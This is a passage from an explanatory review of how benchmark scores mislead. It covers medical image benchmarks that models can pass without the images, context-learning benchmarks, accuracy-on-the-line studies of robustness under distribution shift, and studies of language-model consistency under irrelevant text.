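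One variant replaced a wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but fell for o3. Gu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that models eliminate options when they should admit uncertainty. Some of the rise is expected by chance, since guessing among four diagnoses instead of five succeeds 25% of the time rather than 20%. The models also had no reason to choose "Unknown", because it would have counted as wrong.

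The evidence that models depend on the order of the options is weaker. Without the image, shuffling the options lowered the scores of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 to 6 points but left o4-mini's unchanged. With the image, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by almost 5 points. On 175 questions, 6 points is about ten questions, so these shifts may be mostly noise.

Swapping images tests context sensitivity more directly than removing them, because the model still has the full input. For 40 questions, the researchers substituted an image that fitted one of the wrong options, which made that option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Even so, both models followed the new image about half the time, far more often than chance, so they were using the images, but not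 reliably.

In the last test, most models became less accurate when asked to think step by step on about 100 questions, and only o4-mini improved. Some explanations supported a correct answer with details that were not in the image, or described an image the model had never received.

### What clinicians found in the medical benchmarks

Gu and colleagues also asked clinicians what the benchmarks test. Three board-certified clinicians scored each benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten aspects, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether one could answer from the text alone. The results cover six benchmarks, although the paper gives the number as nine in one place:

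- NEJM demands both complex reasoning and close reading of images.
- JAMA demands reasoning, but the text is mostly enough.
- VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR depend on the images but require little inference.
- OmniMedVQA demands little of either.

The clinicians agreed most closely on whether the text was enough (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their verdict on JAMA fits the small drop in scores. GPT-5's highest score was 87.4%, on OmniMedVQA, the least demanding of the six benchmarks. An average over such different benchmarks would be a poor measure of whether a model can read a scan.

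As with SNLI, the flaw did not change the ranking much. On the 175 questions that need an image, with the image present, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4%, GPT-5 66.3%, o3 61.7%, o4-mini 58.9% and GPT-4o 46.3%, which is close to their order on all the NEJM questions. The clearest difference is that o3 tied with GPT-5 on the full set but answered eight fewer of these 175 questions correctly.

### Benchmarks that need their context

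CL-bench tests whether models can learn something new from a text and apply it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 contexts whose contents models were unlikely to know already. Some are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, while others alter real facts or draw on obscure manuals and recent research. None of the 1,899 tasks is multiple choice. A language model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets them all. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The one model tested without the contexts solved less than 1%.

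*CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same two institutions, does this for everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes, bank statements and workout logs. In one of its 405 tasks, the model must work out from a long, messy chat when and where a book club finally agreed to have dinner. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and the ten models averaged 13.8%. When GPT-5.4 received only the final question, its score fell to 1.7%, or about seven tasks. This was a drop of more than 90%, compared with 4% for GPT-5 on JAMA.

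The strict marking exaggerates this contrast somewhat. With the context, GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of the tasks, so most of its failures were partial successes. An answer written without the context might also meet several criteria and still earn nothing. Deleting the context shows that models need it for full marks, but not how much partial credit they could earn without it.

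Models can score low even when they use the context, because they may use it wrongly. Among GPT-5.4's failed answers on *CL-bench Life*, 80% misused the context and 36% left out something relevant (an answer can do both). In one group chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the channel's creator for the senior figure and treated the woman who made the final decisions as the creator's subordinate.

There is too little overlap to judge whether models with high general scores also lead here. Each ranking covers ten models, and only DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 with a general leaderboard would be compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9. Four models on CL-bench are also nearly tied, scoring between 17.2% and 18.1%. It is clearer that a newer version of a model isn't always better at using context. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.1,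 which surprised Dou and colleagues. They found that GPT-5.2 lost track of causal chains in long contexts and often broke rules that the context had stated.

### Questions that leave out the user's circumstances

Some benchmarks provide no context to remove, even though a good answer would depend on it. For instance, whether coffee is good for you depends on your blood pressure and whether you are pregnant. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research institute AI2, examined 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. Voters on the live Arena site know their own circumstances, but anyone who reuses the queries with other judges loses that information.

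The researchers reversed the check by adding context. For each query, a language model wrote follow-up questions, such as how many people a pumpkin pie has to feed, and possible answers to them. Human checkers considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. The researchers then compared three pairs of models on 1,881 queries under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, which showed whom the models' default answers suited. In the third, both saw it, so the models could adapt their answers.

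Agreement between judges rose by 3 to 10 percentage points when they had the context, and they paid more attention to content and less to style. For one pair of models, the ranking reversed when both could adapt to the user. The circumstances were invented, and one reversal can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model that wins on questions without context may not win when context is added. The default answers tended to suit Western users with high incomes, which a judge without context could not have noticed.

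### Finding the context without acting on it

Even a benchmark that requires context may not show why a model fails to use it. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the relevant information from acting on it. Each item ends with a familiar phrase, such as "Riley spilled the beans", and asks what happened. In this example, the document opens either in a warehouse full of beans or with a team guarding a secret. Up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral text come between the opening and the phrase. Each phrase appears with both a literal and a figurative opening, so a model that always chooses the figurative meaning scores 50%. Without the openings, all eight models scored between 48.6% and 51.4%, so the benchmark passes the deletion check.

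They also asked each model directly which scene the document had described. The key measure is the override rate, which is the share of items a model gets right with the opening, out of those it gets wrong without it. On those items, the models identified the scene at least 98.9% of the time, but their override rates ranged from 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 100%. The models made 19 errors in total on "cold feet", and each time the model chose the figurative meaning even though it had correctly identified the literal scene when asked.

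The questions about the scene and the meaning were in separate prompts, so a model might have identified the scene in one and missed it in the other. But when He and colleagues put both questions in a single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every scene and still got 8% to 10% of the meanings wrong.

Only Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 had perfect override rates. They were also the only models run on their providers' default settings; the researchers switched off extended thinking for the other five. The gap may therefore reflect how long a model reasons before answering more than which model it is, a possibility He and colleagues leave for future work. The English test also covers only 25 expressions, chosen because their usual meanings are so strong.

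Making a model follow its context more closely can also lead it to change a correct answer because of irrelevant text. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques for adjusting how much models rely on context. It tested each with relevant text, text that contradicted what the model had learned, and irrelevant text. Most techniques struggled to handle all three. Many also did better on simple artificial facts than on realistic questions, so a developer who chose a technique by its results on the artificial facts would have overestimated it.

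## Whether robustness rises with accuracy in image and text classifiers

The third check is to compare many models at once. You measure each model's accuracy on the benchmark and on shifted data, which is either altered or taken from another source. You then plot each model as a point, with benchmark accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. For a driving theory test, you would give a few hundred learners both the home test and a foreign one, and see whether those who did best on the first also did best on the second.

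The first studies of whether robustness rises with accuracy used classifiers, which sort images or texts into fixed categories. When researchers plot each classifier's robustness against its accuracy, the points often form a line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) explains what each kind of line suggests.

| Line | What it suggests | Effect of choosing by benchmark score |
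|---|---|---|
| Rising | The shift is mild, and what helps on the benchmark also helps elsewhere | Favours models that do better on the shifted data |
| Vertical | Models with equal benchmark scores do very differently elsewhere | Leaves accuracy on the shifted data to chance |
| Flat and low | The shift is so severe that no model does well | Makes no difference |
| Falling | Something that helps on the benchmark hurts elsewhere | Favours models that do worse on the shifted data |

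### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues ran this check with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Some of their shifts were small. ImageNet-V2, for example, is a second test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its makers closely followed the original procedure. Other shifts were changes a model might meet in use, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The table shows how well a straight line fits the results for some of these shifts. R² is the share of variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

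| Benchmark | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
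| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

These fits use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Points are measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as the step from 50% to 84.1%. On ordinary percentages, a straight line would soon reach the 100% limit.

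On CIFAR-10.2, neural networks and much simpler methods, such as nearest neighbours, fell on the same line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. Changing a model's settings, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Choosing the one of these models with the highest benchmark score would therefore have given close to the best accuracy on the shifted data too.

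Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why such lines arise. Suppose that the items of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy),

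where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale. With the values in their simulation, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 84.1% on the benchmark gets about 75.8% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets about 91.9%. The better model is more accurate on both and also loses fewer points.

This result depends on the random direction being unrelated to what the models have learned. If someone who knows the models picks the direction, the relation can be far from linear.

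Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. When they added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, which fits their theory. The pattern for the wildlife photographs was less regular when they divided the benchmark data differently. They found no precise line for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

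### Effective robustness

A model may do well on shifted data because it is more accurate in general, or because it holds up better than other models of the same accuracy. Researchers can separate these two reasons when shifted accuracy rises with benchmark accuracy across models. Taori and colleagues measured the second with effective robustness in their 2020 work on ImageNet, which Miller and colleagues build on. Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from its benchmark score.

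The trend in the simulation has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale. A model that scores 93.3% on the benchmark is at 1.5 on that scale, so the trend predicts 1.05 on the shifted data, or 85.3%. If the model actually scores 89%, its effective robustness is 3.7 points. A second model that scores 97.7% on the benchmark and 91.9% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of zero, but it is the better choice for either kind of data. Effective robustness is therefore useful for judging a training method, but it is a poor reason by itself to adopt a model.

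When all the candidate models lie on the line, choosing by benchmark score raises shifted accuracy but leaves effective robustness at zero. A model usually needs something other than more of the same training data to rise above the line. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet-trained models to CIFAR-10 without training them on any CIFAR-10 images, the models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, were also slightly above the ordinary line.

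Further training on the benchmark's own data can remove this advantage. According to Teney and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models are above the line early in such training but end up on it. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score may therefore discard one with greater effective robustness, though not necessarily one with higher accuracy on shifted data.

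### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

In Camelyon17, a model must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted data comes from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and that stains and photographs tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the benchmark, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. This spread is close to the vertical line in the first table. A hospital could not have used benchmark scores to pick the best of these models.

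In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explain how this can happen. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may have learned different rules that agree on the benchmark. Because their scores are equal, arbitrary details determine which model the procedure returns.

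To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues vary a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, which determines the starting values of a model's parameters. They then run stress tests on the resulting models to check behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test. One kind of stress test changes the data and measures average accuracy again. For image classifiers, that can mean adding noise to the ImageNet photographs or using ObjectNet, a set of photographs collected in a different way. Another kind divides the ordinary test set by some feature, such as the skin type of the people pictured, and compares accuracy between the groups. A third kind compares a model's answers to several versions of one item, like the versions of the train question.

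The most important result of such a test is how much the copies differ. If every copy fails in the same way, the likely cause is a conflict between the benchmark and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped the model score well, but they would be missing when a doctor used the model to make the diagnosis. If some copies fail and others don't, a better model could be learned from the data, but the training procedure produced it only by luck. In that case, robustness can improve without any loss of benchmark accuracy.

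D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in all the applications they tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Teney and colleagues cite another example, from McCoy and colleagues, in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Copies of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier, had similar accuracy on MultiNLI when trained with different random seeds, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, another test of the same task.

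Random seeds explain only part of the variation in results on Camelyon17. When Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, large differences between models remained. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread substantially but did not eliminate it.

### How a shortcut produces a falling line

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that must tell cows from camels. In its training images, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background is a shortcut. Suppose that the animal's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time everywhere. The background gives it 95% of the time on the benchmark, but only 20% of the time elsewhere, where most of the cows stand on sand. If a model relies on the background for a share w of the photographs and on shape for the rest, its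 accuracies in per cent are:

- Benchmark: 85 + 10w
- Elsewhere: 85 − 65w

For each point the model gains on the benchmark, it loses 6.5 points elsewhere. Choosing by benchmark score favours a model that uses only the background and scores 95% on the benchmark but 20% elsewhere.

A model that considers both cues still has this problem. If the cues' errors are independent, the background is right in 77% of the benchmark photographs where the cues conflict, so the model scores highest by always following the background.

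What happens to the line depends on how reliable the background is in the new photographs:

| Model | Benchmark | Elsewhere, if background is 20% reliable | If 85% reliable | If 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only shape | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Uses each cue half the time | 90% | 52.5% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Uses only the background | 95% | 20% | 85% | 90% |

The line falls if the background is less reliable elsewhere than the shape is. This can happen even when the background usually points to the right answer. At 70% reliability, a model loses 1.5 points elsewhere for each point it gains on the benchmark. If the background is more reliable than the shape even in the new photographs, the line rises, although the models at the top rely completely on the shortcut. If the two cues were equally reliable on the benchmark, every model would score 85% there whatever it relied on, and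 the line would be vertical.

Real models also differ in how well they recognise shapes. Suppose a weak model recognises 70% of shapes and two strong ones recognise 90%. The weak model and one of the strong ones never use the background, so they score 70% and 90% on both the benchmark and the other set. The second strong model uses the background for a fifth of the photographs, and scores 91% on the benchmark and 76% on the other set. Both strong models beat the weak one on both sets, so across many such models, accuracy on the other set might well rise with benchmark accuracy. But the model with the highest benchmark score is 14 points worse on the other set than the other strong model. An overall trend can therefore be a poor guide to choosing between the leading models.

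A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ordinary training can produce this effect. In the simulation, shape predicts which of two classes an example belongs to with about 85% accuracy. Colour matches the correct class with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the shifted data. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the model relied increasingly on colour. Its training accuracy rose towards 99%, while its accuracy on the shifted data fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both datasets.

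*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a similar experiment with text classifiers, comparing standard training with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for cues whose relation to the right answer stays the same across several sets of training data. The experiment covered nine cases, combining three datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut. In all nine, standard training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher on validation data from the training source, but the invariance method scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the researchers reversed the shortcut. Choosing a method by ordinary validation accuracy would therefore have led to the wrong choice in every case, though only because the researchers had built a reversal into the test.

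### Falling lines in real data

Teney and colleagues looked for cases where robustness falls as accuracy rises, using data that nobody had designed to produce this pattern. On Camelyon17, they started with ten copies of an image network, which its developers had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 standard models.

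They then repeated the retraining with a method designed to make the models differ from one another. Each run trained 24 last layers together and penalised them for being sensitive to the same features of the images. This gave another 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies.

For nearly all of the ten networks, as the number of passes changed, standard models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital, although their benchmark accuracies differed very little. The pattern was obvious among the diverse models, whose accuracy at the new hospital first rose with benchmark accuracy and then fell. The model with the highest benchmark score was therefore not the best one for the new hospital.

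Few developers would want most of the diverse models, so those results mainly show what is possible. The standard models are more relevant to practice, because developers often choose between checkpoints whose scores differ slightly. Here, the higher-scoring model was often the worse one for the new hospital.

Earlier studies had missed such patterns, and Teney and colleagues used their own data to show why. When they kept only the standard models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a large earlier study of the same dataset. Comparing different architectures hadn't revealed the falling lines, because different architectures often learn similar rules.

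A study can also miss a decline in robustness as accuracy rises if it discards models with lower benchmark scores. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of images with controlled shortcuts, reported no correlation between benchmark accuracy and robustness. But its models were tuned for the highest benchmark accuracy, and all its methods scored 98–99% on the benchmark. Teney and colleagues object that this range was too narrow for any trend to appear.

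They also tested five other datasets, using several training methods and ten seeds each, and report falling patterns "to different extent" on four:

- In sorting research abstracts from a different period into 172 subjects, there was a clear trade-off between the two scores.
- The trade-off was also clear on waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which the link between bird and background reverses between training and test.
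- In detecting toxic comments, the trade-off was minimal when only the last layer was retrained, but more pronounced with further training of the whole model.
- In classifying yearbook portraits from another period, the line mostly rose, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- In predicting whether patients would soon return to hospital, the line mostly rose, and choosing by shifted accuracy offered only a marginal gain.

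These results suggest that falling lines are less common than "four out of five" implies. The portraits mostly show a rising line, and the designers of waterbirds reversed the shortcut on purpose. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often falling lines occur, but their evidence shows that one can't assume a rising line without checking.

### Whether a rising line is evidence of robustness

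Shortcuts can produce falling lines, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the many rising lines shouldn't reassure us. In their view, many test sets used to measure robustness are misspecified because the shortcuts in them still work. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still showed a rising line.

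Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. A model meant to recognise collapsed lungs learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. A test at a second hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes. Accuracy at the second hospital would still rise with accuracy at the first, because models that were better at detecting tubes would score higher at both.

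Similarly, *Spawrious* points out that the satellite test images come from later years than the training images, but this change does not reverse the shortcuts in the training data. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, the main kind in many robustness datasets, from correlation shift, in which the relation between a cue and the right answer changes. Its example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the link between colour and digit flips.

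The rising lines are valid despite this argument. If a company will use a model on satellite images from later years, it matters that models with higher benchmark scores do better on those images, whatever cues they use. But the lines don't show that the models would also do well if a shortcut stopped working.

According to Stanford HAI's account, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend measuring robustness to shortcuts on test sets without a rising line. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but citing test sets chosen that way as evidence that robustness rarely rises with accuracy would be circular. The lack of a rising line also doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the line, and even to make it fall. A good test therefore also needs direct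 evidence of the shortcut, such as knowing which X-rays show a tube.

The need for labelled data is also hard to avoid. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong shortcut, but not on datasets whose subgroups had none.

### Falling lines inside a rising average

Accuracy on shifted data can also rise with benchmark accuracy overall while models that score higher on the benchmark do worse on a large group of the shifted items. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups using up to 4,200 models per dataset. Their method, OODSelect, searches for the set of shifted items with the lowest correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on those items. The table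 shows the largest group they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted items | Largest group with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
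| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in several artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 in the group of 55,000. These figures are compatible because models that scored higher on the benchmark did much better on the remaining X-rays. A model that loses one point on 77% of the items needs to gain only about 3.3 points on the other 23% to break even.

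Salaudeen and colleagues chose each group of items using some of the models and tested it on others, because a search through thousands of items could turn up a falling line by chance. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had strongly rising lines. The items that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the falling lines don't simply reflect difficult items or wrong labels.

Some of the groups also make sense to a human observer. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The overall trend could mislead a hospital that treats many such patients. The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy the hospital would lose,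 because it measures how consistently the scores move in opposite directions, not how far.

Using many more models than most earlier work, this study again finds that robustness rises with accuracy on average, and that the average hides cases where it falls. But its image models range only from VGG, a 2014 design, to vision transformers, which date from 2020, and its text models only from BERT to GPT-2. Teney and colleagues found that robustness can fall as accuracy rises between checkpoints of a single network. This study pools models from many training runs, so it doesn't test whether that also happens in newer designs.

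None of these results shows what happens with the much larger image models of 2026. More training data won't necessarily remove the problem, because a larger sample from the same source contains the same shortcuts. Teney and colleagues cite a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that CLIP's robustness depends on the kinds of examples in its training data and their proportions, rather than on the amount of data.

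## Whether robustness rises with accuracy in language models

People may word the same question to a language model differently, paste unrelated text in front of it or mention a detail that has no bearing on the answer. Researchers disagree about whether models with higher benchmark scores are more robust to such changes, partly because their studies measure different things.

### The case that robustness comes with mastery

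Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that once a model has mastered a task, it becomes robust on that task without any separate effort. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest, IMDB, asks whether a film review is positive, and the hardest, GPQA, asks graduate-level science questions. They put each question in 24 ways by combining:

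- two wordings of the prompt;
- two numbers of worked examples;
- two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words);
- three kinds of noise: none, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and a random string at each end.

A model is counted as robust on a question if all 24 of its answers agree. This criterion measures consistency rather than robustness, since all 24 answers may be wrong.

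Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset. On IMDB, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, they gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of the questions. The researchers also analysed ToRR, an existing benchmark of ten datasets about reading tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar link for prompts. Among 132,000 prompt variations, those with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style.

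The explanation is plausible, because a stray tab is unlikely to change a model's answer unless another answer is nearly tied with it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it is likely to improve along with scores. They also consider models reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks. But they tested no closed models and made only light changes that preserve the meaning. They caution that the link may not hold for deliberate attacks, changes of meaning or models that use tools.

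### How much consistency accuracy guarantees

Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. Let a be a model's average accuracy over the 24 versions. On N questions, it gives 24N(1 − a) wrong answers in total. Even if each wrong answer falls on a different question, the model gets the remaining questions right in all 24 versions, so its consistency is at least 1 − 24(1 − a).

The study compares its results with a random baseline, a²⁴. This is the consistency of a model that has the same probability, a, of answering each version of each question correctly, independently of its other answers.

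| Accuracy | Guaranteed consistency | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76% | 79% |
| 97% | 28% | 48% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.5% |

The nine models beat this baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ. But almost any model would beat it, because the baseline assumes all questions are equally hard and some are harder than others. Beating it shows only that a model's mistakes tend to fall on the same questions. A model that always got the same 80 of 100 questions right, and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the other 20, would have a consistency of 100% against a baseline of about 0.5%, despite not having mastered those 20.

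One could exclude repeated mistakes by counting only the questions that a model gets right in every version. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report much the same pattern on this count. But the count can't exceed the model's accuracy, so it will tend to rise with accuracy. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right in their original wording and 45 right in every version, while another gets 90 right and then 72. The second model has the higher count, but it loses 20% of its right answers when the wording changes, while the first loses 10%.

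### Steady answers on easy tasks

The figure of 92.4% also reflects differences between tasks more than differences between models. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and differences between the six datasets account for about 87% of the variation in accuracy, as calculated from the published scores. The trend therefore shows mainly that models give steadier answers on easier tasks, whereas leaderboard readers have already settled on a task and want to choose between models.

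The study's own results are less encouraging for that purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Llama 4 Scout was 6 points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b but apparently more consistent, since its published lead over the baseline implies that it was consistent on about 75% of the questions.

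The results from ToRR are mixed too. Across 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on one dataset, WikiTableQuestions, but about −0.1 on another, FinQA. Most of this difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness, 0.63. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies between versions, so a model that fails every version of a question counts as perfectly robust on it. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on FinQA is about 0.6.

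### Answers that change while the average stays the same

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied how irrelevant text affects models' answers to individual questions. They generated ten texts of made-up words, each 10,000 tokens long, which they placed one at a time before questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions per benchmark. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts. The models used no extended reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

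For each question i, let Δ_i be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

- Instability is the average size of the change, whether up or down: (1/N) Σ|Δ_i|.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that suffer most.

Suppose a model's chance of a right answer rises by 0.5 on 10 of 100 questions, falls by 0.5 on another 10 and stays the same on the rest. Its overall accuracy doesn't change, so a leaderboard would show no effect. But the model's instability is (10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5)/100, or 10%, and its worst-tail degradation is 50%.

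Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, it might be right 12 times in one set of 20 attempts and 9 times in another. Instability counts this difference as a change, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where chance lowered the score most. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, drawing both sets of answers from the attempts without added text, and subtracted the average result from their measurements. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%.

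The table compares GPT-5.5 with Mistral Large 3, an open model from the French company Mistral. Each cell gives the corrected figure for GPT-5.5, then for Mistral Large 3. Accuracy is the score without added text.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.2, 74.9 | +0.3, −3.6 | 2.4, 8.3 | 10.0, 47.3 |
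| GPQA | 63.8, 50.7 | +0.6, −3.0 | 4.9, 11.3 | 12.2, 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9, 5.1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.4, 2.7 | 4.3, 12.2 |
| SimpleQA | 50.0, 28.7 | −0.9, −1.8 | 2.4, 9.6 | 11.0, 51.6 |

Mistral Large 3's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by less than 2 points overall, but by about 52 points on the worst tenth of the questions. A second method gives similar results. It picks the worst questions using half of the answers and measures the fall in accuracy on those questions using the other half.

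The published figures for the eight models don't clearly show that robustness rises with accuracy. GPT-5.5 is both more accurate and steadier than Mistral Large 3, but GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% on MMLU-Pro, a point above GPT-5.5, and its worst-tail degradation was 26.2%. Across all eight models, correlations between accuracy and instability range from about −0.7 on GPQA, where more accurate models were steadier, to about 0.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. With so few models, none of these is clearly different from zero. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were also so low that the models had few correct answers that could turn wrong.

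Different questions changed for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Random error can't explain this, because the changes were repeatable within each model. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other. A question's ambiguity didn't predict whether it would change. The model's uncertainty without the added text modestly predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.21), but not its direction. This fits the argument that mastery brings robustness, since a model that has mastered a task is uncertain about fewer questions.

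Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions and answers also caused instability, and so did as few as ten tokens of made-up words. The problem is therefore not limited to 10,000 tokens of gibberish, which few people paste in front of a question. Δ_i may understate the problem because it is an average over ten texts, so if one text helps on a question and another harms, the two effects cancel out.

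Extended reasoning reduces the problem. A low level of reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%. More reasoning didn't always help, and accuracy on some questions still fell sharply even at the highest setting.

### Training that raises both scores and instability

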